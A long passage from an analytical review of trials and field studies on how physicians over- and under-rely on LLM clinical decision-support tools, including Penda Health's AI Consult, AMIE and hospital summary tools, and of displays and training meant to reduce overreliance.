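*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians hardly benefited from using a model that was better than they were. If they followed AI too readily in general, they should have benefited more. The study randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either their usual resources or those resources plus GPT-4 to diagnose up to six difficult cases in an hour. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in the model's training data.

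Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had a median of 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, so the physicians who used it scored much closer to those without it than to the model itself.

Some of this may be underreliance. Sánchez lists the explanations that Goh's team proposed, including that physicians anchored on their own first idea and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Anchoring can therefore lead physicians to ignore good advice as well as follow bad advice, depending on whose answer comes first. But the trial did not test any of these explanations.

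The physicians may also have gotten worse answers from GPT-4 than the researchers did. The researchers developed their prompt over several rounds and entered it with the full text of each case, whereas the physicians received no training in using the model. More than half of them used LLMs less than once a month or had never used one regularly. A physician who ignored a mediocre answer to a vague question would not have been underrelying on the model.

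The scoring may also have widened the gap. Physicians earned points for the final diagnosis and for listing plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and next steps. An LLM can fill in every section, while a physician with ten minutes per case may leave out evidence she considered obvious. The 92% is also based on only three runs through the six cases, and the model's lead over the physicians with usual resources could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points.

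Later trials have been more favourable. Cusacovich and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks when they received information in stages. They also cite others that suggest larger benefits when physicians have had AI training or follow a set procedure for using the model. Sánchez concludes that AI has not improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning, and describes the Goh trial as the only randomised trial of it. Although Sánchez did not aim to find every study, this conclusion relies too heavily on a single trial of a 2023 model.

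The comparison group also affects the size of the measured benefit. Goh and colleagues let both groups use Google and UpToDate, a medical reference, but the physicians without AI in the copilot study had nothing to consult. Any good reference might therefore have produced some of the copilot's 12-point gain. To isolate the effect of AI, a trial would need to give one group ordinary references and another group the same references plus AI, with the same time limit for both.

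Overreliance and underreliance can also occur in the same group of doctors. In the copilot study, physicians who could see the assistant's suggestions chose a different first diagnosis in 16 of the 89 consultations where it was right, and chose its diagnosis in 29 of the 51 where it was wrong. Telling them to trust the assistant less would probably have led them to accept fewer of its wrong diagnoses but also to reject more of its correct ones.

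## What has been found in working clinics

In the experiments described so far, no patient's care depended on the answer. In working clinics, researchers observe ordinary use but seldom know the right answer for each patient, so they rely on physicians who read the notes afterwards, or on what happened to the patients.

Much of this evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, see most of its patients. In February 2024, Penda added an LLM-based tool called AI Consult to its electronic record system.

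### The Kenyan review of 1,469 records

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. In this version of the tool, clinical officers wrote their notes, then clicked a button to get several paragraphs of advice from GPT-4o on diagnosis, tests and treatment. The physicians read the notes from before the advice, the advice itself, and the final notes. The review included no visits without the tool, so the physicians could only make comparisons within each visit.

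The physicians found hallucinations, defined as anything fabricated or clinically inaccurate, in 50 replies (3.4%). Fourteen involved a misread drug name or abbreviation. For example, the model expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". Eight involved a misread measurement, such as an oxygen level of 95% that the model flagged as abnormal, although that level can be normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

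Potentially harmful advice was more common than hallucinations. The physicians found it in 115 replies (7.8%) and rated 37 of these as major safety concerns. The most frequent problems were an unsuitable drug and the omission of an important possible diagnosis. There were only 50 hallucinations, so at least 65 of the 115 replies contained none. A clinic that screened replies only for false statements would therefore miss most of the potentially harmful ones.

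The clinical officers' own initial notes were no safer. The physicians had safety concerns about 547 of them (37%), most often for the same two reasons. The next table shows how often the final notes no longer contained such a risk and how often they followed harmful advice.

| | Existing risk reduced | Harmful advice adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 67 | 25 |
| Partly | 51 | 42 |
| Total | 118 | 67 |

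The paper's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully mitigated, but its results section gives the split shown here.

Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations but reduced only 22% of the existing risks. They conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, but these percentages are hard to compare. A clinician can reduce a risk only by changing her notes, and the advice led to no changes in 62% of visits. She can be counted as adopting harmful advice without changing anything, however, if the model endorses a treatment she has already written down. A later audit of the major concerns found that most were omissions of this sort, in which the model failed to correct an existing mistake. Part of the 58% therefore probably reflects errors that the model missed rather than introduced.

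The review also found a good deal of underreliance. In 362 visits, the clinician kept a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model. Clinicians at Penda told other researchers that they lost confidence in the tool when it suggested drugs that were unavailable or not part of the local protocol.

### Why these counts do not give a net effect

The clinicians had often not finished writing when they clicked the button, so they might have corrected some of the risks without the tool. Because nobody knows what the final notes would have said without it, the difference between 118 and 67 does not show that 51 patients were better off.

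If the clinicians would have corrected 50 of the 118 risks unaided and had already planned 40 of the 67 harmful actions, the tool would be responsible for 68 improvements and 27 harms. If they would have corrected 80 of the risks and had planned only 10 of the harmful actions, it would be responsible for 38 improvements and 57 harms. The review's findings are consistent with both sets of assumptions.

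The counts also treat all risks alike, so removing an unnecessary cough medicine counts as much as adding a dangerous drug. A risk in the notes does not always lead to injury. Agweyu and colleagues report that follow-up found no patient harmed by the model's advice, but 67 cases are too few to rule out an uncommon injury.

Reviewers also differ about what counts as harmful. One member of the panel contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier audit of the same version, in which Penda's own quality team rated 99 of the tool's replies and judged none harmful. If 7.8% of replies had been harmful by the team's standard, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been less than one in a thousand. Almost certainly, either the two groups applied different standards or the replies had changed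 between the audit and the review. A hospital that audits its own tool and finds no harmful replies should have someone from outside read the same replies.

### AI Consult with a comparison group

Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025. The new version ran in the background and checked each stage of the visit as the clinician typed. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician had to acknowledge a red alert but could then ignore it.

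Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians in 15 clinics access to this version, and Korom and colleagues compared the two groups from January to April 2025. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reported figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

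OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, selected the physicians and employed several of the paper's authors. The physicians agreed only slightly better than chance on whether a visit contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Because they could not tell which group a visit came from, random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, not create one. But it makes the absolute numbers uncertain, including the paper's estimate that the tool would prevent 22,000 diagnostic errors a year at Penda.

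A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only what the clinicians wrote. If an alert reminds a clinician to record that a child is drinking normally, her notes improve even if she had already asked the mother. Penda also telephoned patients eight days after the visit. Of those whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

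When the tool's last verdict on the diagnosis was green, the physicians still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits, compared with 46.2% when it was red. For the choice of tests, the error rate was unrelated to the colour. A clinician who treats green as confirmation that her plan is right would be overrelying on the tool, even though its output contains nothing false about the patient.

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes followed within days. In the trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool from April to July 2025. They called the patients after 3 and 14 days, and physicians who did not know the assignments judged whether treatment had failed. Failure included returning with unresolved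 symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

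The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to return with unresolved symptoms for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment is therefore reasonable, but a result that depends on it is weak evidence that the tool helps.

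The trial was too small to detect a modest effect. The researchers had planned it to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, but few changes to routine primary care halve the failure rate. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the first version of AI Consult, available since early 2024, and may have kept habits they learned from it.

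The notes improved with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. There was no detectable difference in patient outcomes, possibly because most people who visit a primary-care clinic with a cough or a fever recover regardless of what is written in their notes.

The physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. They considered 918 definitely or mostly safe, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the physicians judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if all 42 unsafe alerts were among these, the other 674 unjustified responses were to alerts not rated unsafe, so the usual mistake was probably failing to act fully on good advice. Red alerts interrupt clinicians with a warning that they may be wrong,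 and clinicians may be less inclined to accept this than a suggestion that matches their own view.

### Cardiologists who used AMIE

Specialists can presumably catch more of a model's errors in their own field. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, tested this with AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. Nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked with AMIE and another without it. Three subspecialists then compared the assessments without knowing which had been made with AMIE. The records were old, so no patient's treatment depended on the result.

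The subspecialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. The subspecialists preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%.

The cardiologists who used AMIE reported a hallucination of likely clinical significance in 6.5% of cases, or seven patients. The true rate is probably higher, because they could report only the hallucinations they noticed. In one case, AMIE described abnormally thick muscular ridges in the left ventricle that were not in the imaging report. It withdrew the finding when the cardiologist questioned it.

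That exchange shows how a specialist can remove an error, but the trial can't show how many of AMIE's errors the cardiologists corrected or how many of the remaining errors came from AMIE, because the subspecialists did not grade AMIE's own assessments alongside the others. AMIE might also withdraw a correct finding if a cardiologist challenged it, since apparent seniority swayed the models in the Mount Sinai experiments.

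Some errors arose because AMIE had less information than the cardiologists. It received only text reports, without the scan dates. In one case, it concluded that two measurements of heart function contradicted each other and that one must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the scans. A cardiologist with only AMIE's summary could not have discovered this.

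### Whether specialists copied a chatbot's report

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that doctors were copying a model's conclusions. At two hospitals in western China, a chatbot called PreA interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes after patients used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes without it.

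Tao and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell whether a specialist's notes came from a visit with a PreA report. They used 576 notes from such visits and 300 from visits without one, and the classifier did no better than chance. They call this "compelling evidence" that the specialists did not directly adopt the model's content.

This is good evidence that the specialists did not paste in PreA's text, which would have been difficult anyway because the researchers showed them the report on the patient's phone to prevent copying. But a specialist who accepts PreA's diagnosis and writes "gastritis" in her own words produces a note that looks like any other. The classifier would detect this only if PreA's suggestions differed systematically from what specialists usually write.

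The specialists' diagnoses agreed with PreA's in 66.7% of cases, and in most of the others the notes contained no diagnosis to compare. High agreement could mean that PreA was usually right, that the specialists deferred to it, or both. The study could have separated these explanations by having PreA interview some patients without showing the specialist its report, much as the Madrid copilot study hid the assistant's suggestions. It also did not check whether the diagnoses were correct, so it is unclear whether the shorter consultations gave specialists less chance to notice mistakes.

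### Summaries inside hospital record systems

Hospitals increasingly use models to summarise patients' records, the task that went wrong for the woman with chest pain. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated Epic's IP Insights, a summary tool built into the record system of a seven-hospital group. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 hospital stays and drew on an average of only 5.8% of each patient's notes.

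This percentage does not show how much the summaries left out, because hospital notes repeat one another and a few may contain most of the important information. But the other 94% could easily include a letter about a knee replacement. Regenerating a summary also often changed its meaning. Only 37.9% of 385 pairs matched, so two doctors who opened the same record an hour apart might read different accounts of the patient.

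Software divided 671 of the summaries into 40,452 facts and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. When the researchers checked the software against physicians' judgements on five summaries containing 295 facts, the two disagreed on nine facts. If that rate of disagreement held throughout, the true hallucination rate would be about 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms and about 15% if all were missed hallucinations. Five summaries are too few to determine the true rate. The 11.79% is also not directly comparable with the Kenyan 3.4%, which is a rate per reply rather than per fact.

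Of the clinicians surveyed, 45.9% felt comfortable relying on the tool with little verification. Yesil Science presents this as a sign of scepticism, but if the detector is even roughly right, the share can be read as worryingly high.

In smaller pilots, omissions and factual errors seem to be more common than invented content. At Stanford, 11 hospital physicians used summaries written by a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro for ten weeks (TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes the design). According to epocrates, the physicians reported omissions most often (25%), then factual errors (20%), and rarely invented content (2%). Many of the missing items were events that happened after the model wrote its draft overnight, or results stored outside the notes. In a breast surgery clinic, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of the summaries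 and found 45% not thorough enough (*Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*).

In a study of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco, a generative AI model's summaries contained more omissions and inaccuracies than the physicians'. However, Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that physicians were just as likely to include statements that the record did not support. Some of the physicians' unsupported statements may have been true, because a physician who looked after the patient knows things that nobody wrote down. A model has no access to this unrecorded information, so its unsupported statements deserve less trust.

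A pilot at NYU Langone Health came closest to showing whether doctors catch errors in summaries. Across 100 admissions, residents edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but the senior physicians who later reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. A hospital that measured only editing time would have counted the lighter editing as a success. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, relates the findings to automation bias, which fits the results.

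### Whether clinicians lose skill

A doctor who relies on a tool for years may become worse at working without it, and so worse at catching its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which did not involve generative AI. Four centres had introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen. In colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

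The fall in detection was large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused it. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres were also performing many more colonoscopies by the second period, and tired doctors may miss more. Comparison with centres that never introduced the software would have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

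Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but grown used to having polyps marked, and so looked less carefully when the marks were missing. If so, they could recover within days. Testing the same doctors again after several weeks without the software would help to determine whether they had lost skill. The doctors were also experienced, so the study provides little evidence about trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

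No comparable study exists among the Kenyan trials, though Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on automated reasoning could erode skills. Korom and colleagues found a hint that skills might instead improve. The share of visits in which the tool's first rating was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who did not. The clinicians who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes, or at least to write notes that the tool would not flag. They still had the alerts, so the result doesn't show how they would manage without them. A tool that points out problems in a clinician's own plan may preserve her skills better than one that supplies the plan, because she still has to think of a diagnosis first.

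### What incident reports record and miss

After a trial ends, a clinic depends largely on staff to notice harm and report it. At Penda, any staff member can file a safety report, and the customer service team often does so after a patient complains. The reports also cover near misses, errors that could have harmed someone but did not. For each report from a visit with AI Consult, the quality team checked whether the tool's advice could have caused the harm, had failed to prevent it, or would have prevented it if the clinician had acted on it. The team could do this because Penda stores every alert. Korom and colleagues report no case in which the advice actively caused harm.

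No such reports were found in 20,589 visits, but a count of incident reports can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs, because nobody knows what share of harms staff report. If they reported every harm, the result would mean, with 95% confidence, that the tool caused harm in fewer than about one visit in 6,900. If they reported only one harm in 20, the same result would be compatible with harm in as many as one visit in 340.

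Reports are especially likely to miss errors that nobody connects with the software. If the woman with chest pain goes home and collapses, an ambulance may take her to a different hospital, where doctors diagnose a pulmonary embolism. The first hospital may never hear about it. If it does, its report will probably describe only a missed diagnosis. To discover that the summary had left out her knee replacement, someone would have to retrieve the exact text the doctor saw and compare it with several hundred pages of records. Regenerating the summary might not help because, as the Epic evaluation shows, the new version could differ from the one the doctor read.

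Asking clinicians to check their own notes has a similar weakness, because a clinician who overlooked a hallucination when signing a note may well overlook it again. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of software that writes notes from recorded consultations, based its safety findings on such audits. Calling patients finds more. The Kenyan trial reached all but 90 of its participants this way and identified 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, none of which independent reviewers linked to the tool. Few clinics have the resources to call every patient twice, but they could call a random sample and have an outside physician compare each patient's record with the text the tool displayed.

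## Training, displays and workflows that reduce overreliance

Incident reports and follow-up calls reveal errors after the patient has gone home. Hospitals can also try to help doctors catch errors before acting on them, by training doctors or by changing what the screen shows and when. These measures need to make doctors reject more wrong advice without making them reject a lot of right advice. A measure that only makes doctors more suspicious of the tool replaces overreliance with underreliance. Many studies measure how clinicians feel about AI rather than what they decide, and the two can differ.

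### Warnings

The simplest countermeasure to excessive trust in the tool as a whole is a warning under the answer that the model can be wrong. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested such a warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student chose between two plausible diagnoses in each of three cases written to be ambiguous. The students then read feedback, labelled as ChatGPT's, that favoured the other diagnosis, and could switch. They switched in 15.9% of cases when the feedback came with a prominent warning and in 15.3% when it did not.

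Kiyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could not lower their trust further. The design may also explain the low rate of switching, because the students had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The estimate of the warning's effect is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that ranges from halving the odds of switching to more than doubling them. And since both diagnoses fitted each case, the trial didn't test whether a warning protects anyone from plainly wrong advice.

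The paper also reports that the students gave the advice a weight of 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice-taking. In much of that research, people estimate a number and can move part of the way towards the adviser's estimate. These students could only keep or change their diagnosis, so 0.15 is the share who changed it. A student who kept her diagnosis but became much less sure of it counts as having ignored the advice.

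Developers seem to be dropping medical safety warnings, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025). A one-line caution had more effect in the Mount Sinai experiments, where researchers gave it to the model instead of the reader.

### Training

AI-literacy training aims to teach clinicians how models fail, so that they know what to check. It takes far more time than a warning. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points even though they had taken a 20-hour course, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. To measure the effect of such a course, researchers would have to train a random half of a group of physicians and then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

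Practice may teach more than lectures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attend a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then work in a web application that contains a chatbot. An exercise like this can immediately show students which wrong statements they accepted, feedback that doctors in a clinic rarely get.

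Awareness of the risk is already common. Almeshari, Asiri and colleagues (2026), in *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, surveyed 435 students in Saudi Arabia. Only 18% had attended any training on LLMs, but 75% acknowledged that the models can give inaccurate information. Dreher and colleagues interviewed 17 trainee GPs, one of whom said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer. Yet three of the trainees recalled a case in which they had been at risk of letting a model's output strongly influence them.

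Tandon (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of a Hallucination Awareness Scale for Healthcare Professionals*, comes closer to linking awareness with behaviour. One physician told her that a model had suggested acute kidney failure because of a high creatinine level. He knew that models can mix up dates, so he looked up the result and found that it came from an earlier admission. Training should produce more checks like this. But Tandon's survey of 452 professionals measured how confident they were in their diagnoses, not whether the diagnoses were right. Those who were more aware of errors caused by bad data in the record were more confident, while awareness of errors in the model's own reasoning made no significant difference. Greater confidence could come from better checking or simply from believing that one is hard to fool.

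### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people examine a suggestion before they accept it. Doctors used such steps long before LLMs, for example when a checklist required them to rule out an alternative diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cite studies in which steps at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did. They then tested cognitive forcing on AI advice.

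The 199 online participants were not clinicians. Each saw pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary designs, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The researchers compared these with three forcing designs. In one, participants had to click to see the suggestion. In another, they answered before seeing it and could then revise their answer. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

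The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

| | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the share of participants who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%, but they still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because forcing also led participants to reject some right suggestions. On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 80% of the time. That threshold is rough because the averages are rounded. A hospital might also accept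 a small loss of accuracy if forcing prevented the dangerous errors.

The best-known objection to forcing is that users dislike it. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was statistically significant. A stronger pattern was that participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that lets staff choose their favourite display may therefore end up with one that misleads them. Clinicians might mind the delay more than people doing a 15-minute study, since a 30-second wait before each of 40 suggestions adds 20 minutes to a working day. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns writing tasks, warns that too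 much disruption can itself reduce performance.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. When the AI was wrong, success on the whole task rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. On the simpler task of picking the right ingredient, the two groups' gains were similar, at 21 and 17 percentage points.

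Results from medicine are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, most clearly among participants less inclined to effortful thinking. Thinking longer may help little when a case lacks the information needed to settle the question, whereas a person who looks again at a plate of food can see the rice. *Who Does What?* (2026) describes a study of forcing steps against LLM hallucinations, such as reading the material first or highlighting parts of it. The paper warns that forcing can make automation bias worse and refers to "alert fatigue" among physicians, who start ignoring prompts that interrupt them too often.

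### Consulting the model before or after forming a view

Asking a doctor for her own diagnosis before showing her the model's is a forcing step meant to reduce anchoring. If she has already considered a clot in the lung, she can weigh the model's suggestion of muscle strain against it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this order with the reverse in 70 American physicians. They built a version of GPT-4 that analyses a case, compares its diagnoses with the physician's, and comments on where they disagree. In one group, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references such as UpToDate, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise those answers.

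Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%. Those who first answered without AI scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the analysis. The 3-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance, with a confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of consulting the model second to 8 in favour of consulting it first. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). They were also about a minute faster per case, though this difference was not significant in the main analysis.

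These results do not show that physicians should consult the model first. The model alone scored about 90%, well above the unaided physicians, and the researchers planted no errors. Physicians who relied on it more would probably have scored higher, so an order that encouraged anchoring could have raised scores. A trial of overreliance would need enough wrong answers from the model to compare the two orders on those cases separately.

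The gain in the second group may also come partly from taking a second look, because the study had no comparison group that revised its answers without AI. But asking physicians to answer first has a practical advantage. It records what they thought before they saw the advice, so researchers can count how many decisions got worse afterward, which they can't do when the model goes first. In Everett and colleagues' study, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8%.

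The order also affected the model. It was instructed to analyse the case independently, but its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the physician had entered them first, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A doctor who enters "strained muscle" and sees it in the model's list may mistake the repetition for a second opinion. Software could prevent this by running the model on the case before giving it the doctor's answer, which would take no more of the doctor's time.

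After using the system, 99% of the physicians said they were open to AI help with complex reasoning, up from 91%, and nearly all said that the recommendations made them more confident. These answers don't show whether the physicians would have rejected a wrong recommendation.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

Warnings and forcing steps apply equally to every suggestion. In a randomised trial released as a preprint in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues tried to show physicians which suggestions to doubt. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, to set realistic expectations, and a percentage and coloured light meant to show how far to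 trust each recommendation.

According to the trial's registration, three models each give the recommendation a confidence score, and the software averages the scores to set the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The registered raters are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so only the first two are independent of the model that supplied the recommendations.

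Blinded reviewers graded the physicians' reasoning, and the group with the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the drop caused by flawed advice in the same research team's earlier trial, although the model and the participants were different. This result is the most direct evidence here that a display can improve physicians' decisions when some of an LLM's advice is wrong, but the confidence interval includes gains too small to matter much. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so physicians with the nudges may still have done worse on the cases with flawed advice than they would have alone.

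The trial also tested the two cues only together. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it works like a general warning, and general warnings had little effect in the student trial. The light probably accounted for most of the effect, but only a trial that tested the cues separately could confirm this.

The number of planted errors is a bigger problem. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each of them. If the tool were wrong in 5% of cases, the same effect would raise the average by less than one point. The light would also become less trustworthy. The next table uses invented figures, with the light turning red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones.

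| Recommendations that are wrong | Red lights per 1,000 recommendations | Red lights that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 89% |
| 20% | 240 | 67% |
| 5% | 135 | 30% |
| 1% | 107 | 7% |

In the first row, a physician who trusts the red light is nearly always right. In the last row, she checks about 12 sound recommendations for every wrong one she finds. She may well start to ignore the light, and even if she doesn't, she will lose time on false alarms. These false alarms are probably the main drawback of such a display, since querying three more models adds only a short delay.

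The light may also miss more errors in ordinary use than it did in the trial. A capable model may easily recognise an error that a researcher planted in a text, but it may be prone to the same natural errors as similar models. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 90%. A planted overdose might get ratings of 30%, 40% and 35%, which would turn the light red. In the chest-pain case, all three raters would read the same summary, which omits the knee replacement, and might rate the strained muscle at 90%, 95% and 94%. The average of 93% would turn the light orange. Researchers could test this with recommendations that the model got wrong on its own.

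### Links from claims to their sources

Links to source documents address a different cause of overreliance, the time it takes to check an answer. The software links each statement in a summary to the letter or test result it came from, and the doctor clicks to see the original. If the tool for the woman with chest pain had worked this way, the line about a normal heart scan would have had no link, or a link to a document that did not mention a normal scan.

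*AI Watchdog* cites indirect evidence that this should help. In five studies with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In another experiment it cites, a complete solution protected people from wrong answers better than a partial one, perhaps because it gave them more to check. A link to the exact sentence in a letter makes checking easier, but a link to a 40-page guideline hardly helps.

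A doctor who spends 15 seconds checking each of 20 claims in a summary needs five minutes, about as long as some whole consultations. She will probably check only a few, and the OpenEvidence interviews suggest those may be the ones that already surprised her. Links she never opens could also reassure her, although even a genuine quote may support only part of a claim.

Links also can't reveal a content omission. The summary left out the knee replacement, so there is no claim about it to click on. To expose the omission, a display would have to list the operations and letters in the record that the summary did not use.

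### Showing advice only when confidence is high

A tool can hide doubtful advice instead of marking it, so that the doctor can't follow it. Developers usually assume that the doctor then decides as she would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine American states.

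The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases based on real records. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these, and each disease had its own treatment. The clinicians handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each disease. For 125 clinicians, the AI showed every score. For the other 134, it replaced wrong scores with a message that the model "defers to you" and showed the rest. The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's score was wrong and a few for which the researchers deliberately hid a correct score.

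| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong scores removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it was not. Or the diseases with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Fatigue could also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first.

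Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may teach people what a deferral means. But the clinicians with that experience were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

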